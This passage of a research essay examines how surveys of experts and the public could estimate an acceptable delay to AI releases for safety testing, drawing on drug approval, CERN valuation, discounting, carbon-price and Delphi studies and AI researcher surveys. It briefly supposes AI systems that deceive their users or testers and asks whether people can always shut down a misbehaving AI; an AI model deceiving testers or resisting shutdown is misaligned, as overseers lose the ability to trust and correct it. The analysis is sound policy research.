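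The results of a finished trial do not always decide whether a drug keeps its approval. The FDA converted 51 of the 90 early approvals to regular ones, but only 25 of those 51 had evidence that patients lived longer. In a doctoral thesis, *The trade‑off between faster access and evidentiary certainty*, Forrest (2025) found that many decisions to convert or withdraw an approval diverged from the results of the trials the FDA had required. There may have been good reasons in particular cases. But a patient who agrees to wait for a trial presumably assumes that somebody will act on the results. Similarly, an AI expert might reasonably refuse to wait for tests if a company could release its system regardless of the results.

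### Paying for the Higgs boson

Evidence about a drug helps people decide whether to take it, but the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 had no such use. Physicists found the particle, which helps explain why matter has mass, with the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva run by the European laboratory CERN. In *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research*, Catalano, Florio and Giffoni (2016) studied whether people would pay for such a discovery anyway.

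Interviewers questioned 1,022 students from more than 30 degree courses at universities in Italy, France, Spain and Britain. The students read a shortened Wikipedia article about the collider, with five photographs. They then said whether they would make a single contribution of €30, and how much they would pay each year if a 30-year tax were proposed. The choices for the tax were nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2. The researchers based the €1 option on a CERN physicist's remark that the laboratory cost each taxpayer a cup of coffee a year.

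Only 14 percent of the students agreed to pay €30 at once, while 49 percent refused and 37 percent did not know. Yet 65 percent would pay at least €1 a year for 30 years, which comes to at least €30. Interest rates don't explain the difference. At 5 percent a year, €2 annually for 30 years is worth about €31 today, and 43 percent chose that option. Some may have been short of cash, since 70 percent had no income of their own, and the annual question did not allow "don't know". But it also seems likely that €2 a year felt negligible. Similarly, experts who reject a one-year AI pause might agree to extend a pause by one month twelve times in a row.

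Catalano and colleagues estimated an average value of €7.70 per person from the answers to the €30 question. They excluded 282 people who had twice answered "don't know" and capped each person's value at €30. The estimate is fragile because every student saw the same price, so the data don't show how support rises as the price falls. Of the 740 remaining students, 147 would pay €30, so the average must be at least €6. It could be almost anything between that and €30, and the statistical model determines where in that range the estimate falls.

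Multiplying €7.70 by the 481 million adults in CERN's member states gives €3.7 billion. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (2016), a cost-benefit analysis, also used the student survey to value the collider's discoveries. However, students interested in science are not typical taxpayers, and those who thought research infrastructure was important were more likely to pay.

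Later work was better designed. For *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN* (Florio and Giffoni, 2020), a polling company surveyed 1,005 French taxpayers about a new accelerator. The researchers proposed a tax increase, varied the price, told people that CERN would use the results to advise its member governments, and asked them to promise honest answers. A slim majority said they would pay more tax, and estimated willingness to pay was higher than what the French already contributed.

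CERN has since used a larger survey to support its plans for a new collider. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) draws on answers from nearly 10,500 people in nine countries and estimates that the public would pay 20 times the project's cost. In Japan the mean was 10 Swiss francs but the median was zero, so at least half of the Japanese respondents would have paid nothing.

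### Knowledge as an end and as a means

Catalano and colleagues distinguish several reasons people pay for things they do not use. Option value comes from a future use that people can foresee. Quasi-option value comes from uses that nobody can foresee yet, when a decision made now cannot be undone. Existence value comes from the pleasure of knowing that something exists or, in this case, that physicists have discovered it. The students' payments were meant to measure existence value.

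Safety knowledge is valuable mainly because it informs decisions, so it is worth a delay only if it could change one. Existence value doesn't depend on anyone's decision, which is why the Higgs boson can be as interesting to a physicist who can do nothing with it as to one who can.

An AI expert may have both motives. Someone who studies how neural networks work might accept a six-month delay partly out of curiosity about why a system deceives its users. Satisfying that curiosity benefits the expert, but it is a poor reason to make everyone else wait. It also rarely requires a delay, because scientists can usually still study a system after its release.

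Researchers could separate the motives by varying when the results arrive. In one version of the survey, the tests would finish before the release decision, and in the other, the same tests would finish a month after it. Someone who values the knowledge only for improving the decision should accept much less delay in the second version, or none, unless the company could still withdraw the system. If the two answers hardly differ, the survey is measuring something closer to interest in the knowledge for its own sake, like the students' interest in the Higgs boson.

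The French survey shows how easily the motives mix. It was meant to measure what people would pay for apparently useless discoveries, but its background material mentioned that CERN's technology had been used in medicine, chemistry and national security. A taxpayer who said yes may have been thinking of practical benefits, such as better cancer scanners.

### From patients to AI experts

Forrest and colleagues' survey shows that people can answer questions about how many months they would wait for better evidence. But the estimates were precise only because the sample was large. The 180 respondents who had had cancer, 21 percent of the total, answered 12 questions each. They would wait 22.78 months for strong evidence, with a confidence interval from about 9 to 37 months. A similar survey of 200 AI experts could easily be as imprecise, and a regulator could do little with an estimate of somewhere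 between nine months and three years.

An answer about waiting for a cancer drug also means something different from an answer about delaying AI. A cancer patient weighs their own chance of early treatment against the risk to their own health, and can refuse the drug even after it is approved. One of the women interviewed said that anyone facing death "gets to choose" whether to try something new. With AI, the people who would benefit soonest from a system may not be the people it would harm, and nobody can decline the risk that a released system poses to everyone.

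Experts would lose little from an AI delay, so averaging their personal willingness to wait would give the wrong number. Asking them to answer for society avoids this problem only if the scenario tells them who would be waiting and for what.

People also give different answers for themselves and for others. Mickle and colleagues found that participants' views about which treatments other patients should be able to choose did not always match their own preferences. The French taxpayers in Florio and Giffoni's survey were voting on something that everyone would pay for and receive, which is closer to the AI case, though each still answered about their own money. A survey could ask AI experts both how long they would wait if the system affected only them and how long everyone should wait. A large gap between the answers would show that the experts were not just reporting their own impatience,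 though it would not show that they had judged other people's impatience correctly.

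## Economists and climate scientists as survey respondents

An AI expert who answers "six months" to a question about delay may be stating a belief about facts, such as how much a six-month test would reveal. The answer may also be a personal preference, an ethical judgement about the risks society should run, or a prediction of what the public would tolerate. Measuring each of these requires different respondents and a different way of combining their answers.

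| Meaning of the answer | Example question | Whom to ask | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about facts | How likely is the test to catch a deceptive system? | People who know the tests | Average them, with more weight on people who have forecast well before |
| Personal preference | How long would you wait to use the system? | A random sample of future users | Add up the values, or count votes |
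| Ethical judgement | How long should everyone wait? | Citizens or their representatives | Debate and vote, and report the disagreement |
| Prediction of public opinion | How long would most voters agree to wait? | People who study public opinion | Average them, then check against a survey of voters |

The method of combining experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose one economist says governments should discount future benefits by 1 percent a year, and another says 5 percent. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at the lower rate and $7,600 at the higher. If both economists are forecasting the same interest rate, the true rate may well lie between their answers, and more forecasts would help to find it. At the average of 3 percent, the benefit is worth $52,000. But more answers won't settle a disagreement about what people alive today owe to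 later generations. In that case, an official who wants to give both views equal weight might average the two values instead of the two rates, which gives about $189,000, the same as discounting by 1.7 percent.

### Asking for the discount rate in parts

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, tried to separate forecasts from ethical judgments. They listed 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and 185 of them (30 percent) answered with numbers. Each expert imagined advising an international organisation on projects that would affect future generations, and recommended a single discount rate.

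The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent and a median of 2 percent. The experts also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and 77 percent of these ranges included 2 percent. Asking for ranges is a good way to handle ethical disagreement, because it helps researchers find a policy that most people can accept without having to assume that the average is correct. An AI survey could likewise ask each expert for the shortest and longest delay they would find acceptable.

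The experts also gave separate figures for the parts of a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person, which has to be forecast. The rate of pure time preference, *δ*, is how much less well-being counts just because it comes later, and choosing it is largely an ethical matter. *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It is harder to classify, because some economists treat it as a judgement about inequality and others estimate it from people's behaviour.

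Only 36 experts recommended the discount rate that the formula gives when applied to their own figures. The rates from the formula average 3.48 percent, while the recommended rates average 2.27 percent. A payment of $1 million in a century is worth about $33,000 today at the higher rate and about $106,000 at the lower one.

The group's medians alone would have hidden the inconsistencies in individual experts' answers. The median answers were 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 for *η* and 1.6 percent for growth. Together these give a discount rate of 2.1 percent, almost exactly the median recommendation. But the median of the rates implied by each expert's own answers is 3 percent. If researchers asked some AI experts for probabilities and others for acceptable delays, the averages might look consistent even if no individual expert would have answered both questions consistently.

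Drupp and colleagues conclude that most of the experts do not follow the simple formula, and many experts gave good reasons for departing from it. Uncertain growth is a reason to put more aside for the future, for example, and a fuller version of the rule therefore subtracts

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta(\eta+1)\,\sigma^2$$

where *σ* is the volatility of growth. With the average *η* of 1.35 and a volatility of 3.6 percent, the correction is only 0.2 points. To explain the whole gap for experts who recommended less than the formula implies, volatility would have to average 11 percent. Other experts argued that nature will become scarcer and so more valuable, and they recommended rates about one point lower than their colleagues.

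A less flattering explanation is that some experts recommended a rate they knew to be respectable instead of calculating it from their other answers. The recommended rates had a standard deviation of 1.62 points, while the rates implied by those other answers had a standard deviation of 3.52 points and ranged from −2 to 26 percent. An extra point of pure time preference was associated with a recommended rate only 0.34 points higher, although under the formula it should add a full point. Noisy answers or the experts' more elaborate theories could account for some of this difference. The survey can't separate these explanations because it made comments optional and did not ask anyone to reconcile their figures. An AI survey could show experts what their probabilities imply about delay and ask which answer they want to change.

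### A carbon price from the odds of disaster

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, asked experts mainly for their beliefs and did the valuation himself. He was estimating the social cost of carbon, the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. Economists usually calculate it with large computer models, but in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) argues that these models are of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and that this chance largely determines the social cost.

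He asked experts how likely climate change was to reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent if governments took no further action. He also asked how fast emissions could grow, or how fast they would have to fall, to make a loss of 20 percent or more very unlikely. From these answers he estimated the benefit *B* of ruling out the worst losses and the total cut in emissions Δ*E* that this would take. The carbon price is

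$$S = \frac{B}{\Delta E}$$

Pindyck describes an expert who sees a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent of GDP and a 4 percent chance of losing half. In his example, emissions would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, and making them fall by 2 percent a year would rule out both losses. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the benefit is $89 trillion and the cut is 1.1 trillion tons, so each ton does about $81 of harm.

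Most of the real experts were more pessimistic. Pindyck calculated a carbon price for each respondent, and the average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists, compared with the US government's figure of roughly $40. About a third of the individual prices were below $100, but a few exceeded $1,000. He used the same 3 percent discount rate for everyone, so the prices vary mainly because respondents held different beliefs about damage.

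The gap between economists and climate scientists depends partly on how the price is calculated. Pindyck also fitted a single curve to all the probabilities from each group. Depending on the type of curve, the price was then $149 to $348 for economists and $200 to $270 for climate scientists, and with one of the three curves it was higher for economists. These estimates used each group's own average discount rate, which was slightly lower for economists and so raised their price.

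To answer the question, respondents also had to combine climate scientists' knowledge of warming with economists' knowledge of GDP, and only 80 said they were experts in both fields. Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed using experts' answers to calibrate the computer models rather than replace them, which could leave respondents with less to work out themselves. The same difficulty arises in surveys about AI, since someone who can say how often a test misses deception may know little about how a month's delay would affect hospitals.

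Pindyck's questions also contained hidden value judgements. He told respondents to define GDP broadly enough to cover illness, deaths and damage to ecosystems. Before estimating the chance of a 20 percent loss of GDP, a biologist would have to decide how much lost income is equivalent to the loss of a coral reef. Two people who expected the same physical events could therefore give different probabilities.

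Pindyck contacted 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 responded, and he discarded some 400 responses that were incomplete or made no sense. Some people gave a larger loss a higher probability than a smaller one, which is impossible when the question is about losses of *at least* a given size. Pindyck kept such answers if he could read them as separate probabilities for each size of loss. Dropping the rest is reasonable, but the results reflect the views of about 9 percent of the experts he contacted, and those who are best at answering probability questions do not necessarily know the most about the climate.

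People with strong opinions may also have been keener to reply, and may have exaggerated the danger to influence policy. Pindyck could not check for this, because he had promised confidentiality and kept no information that would identify anyone. Drupp's team could compare respondents with nonrespondents. They contacted 60 nonrespondents again, and 13 recommended a rate. The mean of those rates was 2.02 percent, fairly close to the original 2.27. This is reassuring, but it is a weak check because few of the people who refused the first time answered the second time. Europeans were overrepresented and preferred lower rates, but weighting them by their share of the list would raise the mean only to about 2.35 percent.

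Pindyck's estimates fell by about half when he kept only people who felt fairly confident about their probabilities. When he also removed more of the extreme answers, the estimates fell to between $67 and $86. But confident respondents are not necessarily accurate, and nobody will be able to check these forecasts before 2066. Pindyck leaves readers to choose between about $80 and $200, depending on whom they consider an expert.

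### Guessing what households would pay

In *Using the Delphi method to value protection of the Amazon rainforest* (2017), Strand, Carson and colleagues asked more than 200 environmental valuation specialists from 37 countries to predict what households in their own countries would say they would pay to protect the forest, rather than to say how much it was worth to them personally. This was far cheaper than surveying the public in every country.

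The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, works in rounds. Experts first answer alone. The researchers then show them how everyone answered, without names, and each expert may revise. The anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without embarrassment. Experts may still move towards the middle merely because the other answers are there, so agreement in the last round does not prove that anyone has learned anything.

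In *A "Delphi Exercise" as a Tool in Amazon Rainforest Valuation* (Carson, Navrud and colleagues, 2014), valuation specialists' predictions of what households would pay ranged from between $4 and $36 a year in 12 Asian countries to nearly $100 in Canada, Germany and Norway. The predictions rose roughly in proportion to income, which is plausible. But valuation specialists all know that richer people tend to pay more, so the pattern shows only that they applied the theory consistently.

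*The Reliability of Delphi Surveys and Benefit Transfer to Predict Outcomes* (Dugstad and Navrud, 2022) reports a better test, a 2018 survey that presented the same two plans to 300 Norwegian households. Plan A would prevent any further loss of forest or species by 2050, while Plan B would allow some loss.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian experts' prediction, second round | NOK 639 | NOK 549 | NOK 90 |
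| Households' average answer | NOK 945 | NOK 677 | NOK 268 |

The experts' predictions were about a third too low for Plan A and a fifth too low for Plan B. Their first-round predictions were even lower, so the second round reduced the error. But there were only three Norwegian experts, and in the second round one raised their figure for Plan A and another lowered theirs. With larger groups of European experts and other ways of averaging the households' answers, the errors ranged from 12 to 56 percent.

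The obvious alternative was to adjust the results of a North American survey for income. This produced larger errors, of 49 to 141 percent, mainly because Dugstad and Navrud first assumed that payments rise in proportion to the amount of forest saved. When they instead assumed a smaller rise, in line with the Norwegian households' answers, the adjusted figures were more accurate than the experts' predictions. But a researcher who had not yet surveyed the households could not have known how much smaller a rise to assume.

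The households' and experts' figures were both hypothetical. If the households overstated what they would pay, the experts' lower figures might have been closer to the amount they would actually pay. The study therefore tests whether experts can predict survey responses, but it doesn't establish whether those responses measure what people value.

### Do experts choose as the public would?

Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi (2011), in *Do EPA Administrators Recommend Environmental Policies That Citizens Want?*, gave the same choice experiment on clean air and the marine environment to Swedish citizens and to staff at Sweden's environmental protection agency. The two groups ranked the attributes differently.

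But the officials were also told to choose what they would recommend as policy, while the citizens were told to choose as private individuals. Each group might have chosen more like the other if given the other's instructions. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the question, researchers would need to give both groups both sets of instructions. Any study that compares AI experts' views on what society should do with the public's own willingness to wait would need to do the same.

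Experts may be better at predicting how people rank things by value than how much they would pay for them. Dugstad and Navrud cite a Spanish study in which expert opinion helped predict how households valued national parks relative to one another. If that holds for AI, specialists could help decide which safety tests to include in a public survey, even if their guesses about how long a delay the public would accept were unreliable.

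Experts make the usual mistakes too. The Norwegian specialists predicted only a third of the difference that households saw between the two forest plans, perhaps because they had read so much about scope insensitivity. Pindyck points out that small probabilities create another problem, because answers can't fall below zero. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, an expert's estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. Averaging more answers will not remove the resulting upward bias, though the median is less affected by it.

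### Who should set the values

The main argument for surveying experts is that they understand the subject. Explaining to the public how an AI system might deceive its testers would probably take even longer than the Exxon Valdez interviewers needed to explain the spill. Governments also already consult specialists on discounting. Twelve of the 13 members of a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency took part in Drupp and colleagues' survey. A wider survey at least shows officials whether the few specialists they consult have typical views.

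Experts still have no mandate to set values for everyone else. One of Drupp's respondents wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number". Defenders of expert surveys can reply that specialists have thought longer about the ethics too, and know the objections to each position. That makes their arguments worth hearing, but it is a poor reason to count how many of them hold each view, because an argument for treating generations equally is no stronger when 70 economists accept it than when seven do.

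Elected politicians aren't necessarily good at predicting what people want, either. Between 2008 and 2018, Norway's government gave Brazil about NOK 350 a year per Norwegian household to protect the Amazon, well under half of what households later said they would pay for Plan A. Politicians may have had good reasons to spend less, and they were not trying to match a survey. But voters can remove politicians if they dislike the decision, and they can't remove a panel of economists.

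Shared schooling is another problem, because experts who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* experts have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With 185 experts and a correlation of just 0.2, that is about five. Surveying another thousand people from the same departments would hardly help, whereas a few people trained in a different field might.

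Discounting shows signs of such shared influence. In a survey published in 2001, Martin Weitzman asked over 2,000 economists, most of them not specialists, for a discount rate to apply to climate policy. Their answers ran from −3 to 27 percent and averaged nearly 4 percent. The specialists' recommendations were lower and much closer together, which may mean that they knew more. But Drupp and colleagues also suggest that newer writing on discounting persuaded established economists to lower their rates. The specialists' agreement is therefore progress only if that literature is right, since they would share any error in it.

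The formula applies only to answers that can be wrong. Experts who share an ethical view may represent one school of thought, but they are not making correlated errors. A more diverse group would show officials a wider range of views, though diversity would not give the experts a mandate to decide.

One response is to have experts estimate how often each test would catch a dangerous system, then have a random sample of the public choose between delays after hearing those estimates. This resembles the Exxon Valdez survey, in which scientists supplied the facts about the birds and households did the valuing. Estimating and valuing can never be fully separated, as Pindyck's broad definition of GDP shows, and laypeople may not believe the experts' figures. The experts could no longer vote for a delay, but they would know how their estimates would be used. An expert who wanted a longer delay could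 say that the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems while believing it catches 60.

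## What surveys of AI researchers have asked about pace and risk

The best-known question about the pace of AI comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of them said what rate of global AI progress over the following five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future".

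| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4 percent preferred faster progress and 34.7 percent preferred slower. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This was sensible, because people who favour a slowdown only if rivals also slow down would not otherwise have known how to answer. But respondents were not told what a slowdown would achieve or how long a delay it would cause. "Somewhat slower" might mean a few weeks lost each year to one person and half the speed to another.

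The answers also mix beliefs with values. One researcher may prefer slower progress because safety research would have time to catch up, while another may dislike rapid change even when it is safe. A test result could change the first researcher's mind but probably not the second's.

In the same survey, 70 percent of those asked said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does, about twice the share who preferred slower progress. Perhaps many researchers want more safety knowledge but wouldn't accept a delay to get it, or perhaps they think that extra funding would produce it without one. Respondents didn't have to give anything up for the research, so we can't tell from their answers which view they held.

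AI Impacts sent invitations to 18,459 working e-mail addresses and got a 15 percent response rate. The team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that the subject would not affect who took part. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that nonrespondents held different views and found none that would change the results much.

The answers are now three years old, and "current speed" meant the speed of 2023. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. About a year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Someone who was happy with the current speed when they expected this in 2060 might not feel that way if they came to expect it much sooner.

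### What newer surveys of experts add

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey with a blunter question about pace. The team contacted about 99,500 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". They were much more likely to agree if they thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) was inevitable. This is a question about policy, but disagreement is hard to interpret because it could mean support for anything from one extra week of testing to a ten-year ban.

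O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as able to predict the future and for asking them to put a probability on human extinction. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named an existential risk, 1.6 percent named the speed of development, and 1 percent worried that progress would slow down.

That does not necessarily contradict Grace and colleagues, who found that 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. An official deciding about delay needs to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, much more than which one comes to mind first.

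O'Donovan and colleagues came closer to asking about a trade-off when they asked about explanations. Earlier surveys had asked the British public whether they would give up some of an AI system's accuracy to know why it makes its decisions. AI researchers cared less about explanations, on average, than the public did. This suggests that knowing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make people willing to give up more to understand it, although the trade-off here involved accuracy rather than time.

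In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. The question was about values, but it was loaded, because few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. The word "acceptable" also leaves open how much benefit anyone would give up.

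Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about policy more directly. He asked 111 people with training or work experience in AI, about 10 percent of those he had e-mailed, when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", but there was little agreement within or between the professions.

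Respondents' preferred timing correlated with their beliefs about control. On a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. If such beliefs caused the disagreement about timing, good evidence about whether people can shut down advanced systems might reduce it. But people could also be adopting beliefs that justify the timing they prefer.

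Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies, and found that opinions barely changed. This is only weak evidence that experts resist changing their minds. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Many of them had also probably seen the arguments in the readings before, whereas a safety test would produce new information.

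People don't have to give anything up to agree with a statement, so they can agree with one that stresses a risk and another that downplays it. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but holding them doesn't show how long someone would wait for a safety test.

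*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected more detailed beliefs about risk in a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

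For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was about 22 percent without the measures and 12 percent with them. If the measures included a delay, an official could use estimates like these to calculate how much delay is worthwhile. But the researchers described the measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also did not ask what the measures would cost or which ones would work.

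The broad definition of catastrophe is a further obstacle. It covered any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as less tangible damage such as the collapse of democracy, so the experts' probabilities are compatible with outcomes of very different severity. Suppose a delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and, as in an earlier example, each month of delay led to 10,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill one million people, the delay would prevent 100,000 expected deaths and be worthwhile for up to ten months. If it would kill all eight billion, the limit would be about 6,700 years.

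Saeri and colleagues usefully treat disputes about who is exposed to a risk as mainly factual, and disputes about who is responsible for dealing with it as mainly ethical. More evidence could help settle the factual disputes, but a Delphi study can reveal the ethical ones without settling them.

Experts were most worried in a much smaller survey of 59 people, taken in February 2026 before a meeting of AI safety leaders. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People often join AI safety because they already fear AI, so the median describes that field rather than AI researchers in general.

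The same 59 people said whether various causes should get more or fewer resources. It was unclear whether more for one meant less for another. A slowdown was not among the causes, but one respondent wanted to add it as a separate category and give it "much more".

### What pollsters have asked the public

Pollsters have asked the public more explicitly about the conflict between speed and safety. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of American adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. Yet 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

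This 80 percent isn't comparable to the 34.7 percent of researchers who preferred slower progress, because the two surveys asked very different questions. Gallup presented slower development as a side effect of something people want, while AI Impacts offered it without any benefit. Gallup also asked about *keeping* rules, which may have appealed to people who simply dislike change. To find out whether the public is more cautious than researchers, somebody would have to ask both groups both questions.

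Neither Gallup's respondents nor its readers know how much the rules would slow development. Some of the 80 percent who supported the rules might change their minds if they delayed development by more than a month, while others might accept a delay of ten years.

Ratings don't show how much delay experts would accept for more safety knowledge either. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked academic AI experts and members of the public to rate many possible AI developments for risk, benefit, overall value and likelihood, then compared how the two groups trade off risk against benefit. This can show which group gives more weight to risk, but the results are in points on a rating scale, which can't be converted into months.

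A conjoint experiment, which is what political scientists usually call a choice experiment, looks more promising. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had one of two options for each of three attributes:

| Attribute | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or strengthen technological innovation in AI |
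| Who develops it | Government authorities, or technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level, or international level |

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two attributes. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was also weaker among people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs, a group that would include most AI experts.

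The 12-point gap is a difference between marginal means. A marginal mean is how often people choose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over its other features. Since people always choose one proposal from each pair, the average is 50 percent, and a 12-point gap implies about 56 percent for safety and 44 percent for innovation.

These figures understate how often people preferred safety when they had to choose. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. When two safety proposals compete, exactly one wins, so they add a success rate of one half whatever people think of safety. If *q* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

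$$0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.57\,q = 0.56$$

and *q* is about 61 percent. A marginal mean therefore depends partly on how often the researchers paired like with like, and readers should not treat it as the share of people who hold a view.

In the experiment, changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety affected choices about four times as much as changing its author from a technology firm to a government. Someone with average preferences would therefore accept rules written by firms to get rules aimed at safety.

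But this result doesn't show how much innovation people would give up, because the experiment didn't quantify either safety or innovation. Estimating willingness to wait requires knowing how much weight respondents put on a month of delay, and the experiment didn't ask about delays of any length. A larger sample would not fix this. A respondent could even choose every safety proposal while expecting AI to advance just as fast as before.

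If one attribute had been a delay of three, six or twelve months, and another the share of dangerous systems that a test would catch, the same method could have estimated how many months of delay people would accept for a test that catches more of them. Lundgren and Tallberg were studying which broad kinds of regulation people prefer, and two options per attribute were enough for that.

### Changing the words changes the answer

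Even if a question specified amounts, the answers would depend on its wording. AI Impacts asked a random half of its respondents for the probability that an event would happen by fixed dates, and the other half for the dates by which it would reach fixed probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

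A survey on delay would face the same choice. Experts could estimate how likely researchers are to learn within six months whether a system deceives its users, or how many months researchers would need for an even chance of learning it. Answers to the two questions might imply quite different speeds of learning, and nobody knows which would be more accurate.

The combined forecast also depended on whether respondents were asked about tasks or occupations. It gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Other differences may explain part of the 69-year gap. For example, the people asked about occupations first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

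AI Impacts also asked about extinction in three ways, each with a different group of researchers:

| Cause of human extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Researchers who were asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those who were asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first. The same thing happened in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps a specific cause seems more likely because it is easier to imagine. If so, experts might accept a longer delay for a test that detects loss of control than for a broader test that detects this and every other danger.

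In the most extreme example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and completed the phrase "1 in X".

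In the earlier calculation, with eight billion lives at stake and 10,000 deaths for each month of delay, a 5 percent probability would justify a delay of more than 3,000 years if it removed the danger, while a probability of 1 in 15 million would justify less than two days. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' experience with numbers might protect them from some of this effect, and found that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But no experiment appears to have tested AI researchers with the same two formats.

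Bouchard's main target was a newer project in which the institute repeatedly surveys the same experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

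Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less had no lower option, and seeing such a scenario labelled "slow" may have raised their idea of normal progress. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The effect of the labels is unknown because nobody gave a second group different scenarios.

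A more serious problem was that the experts had not given the probability of rapid progress at all. They had predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two numbers differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects a share *a* of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and expects a share *b* to call it rapid if it isn't. The average share they expect is

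$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The institute penalised the square of each error, so with *p* at 23 percent, *a* at about 85 percent and *b* at 20 percent, the best answer was 35 percent. If it had penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would have been 20 percent, the share expected in the likelier case. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question, and others may have too.

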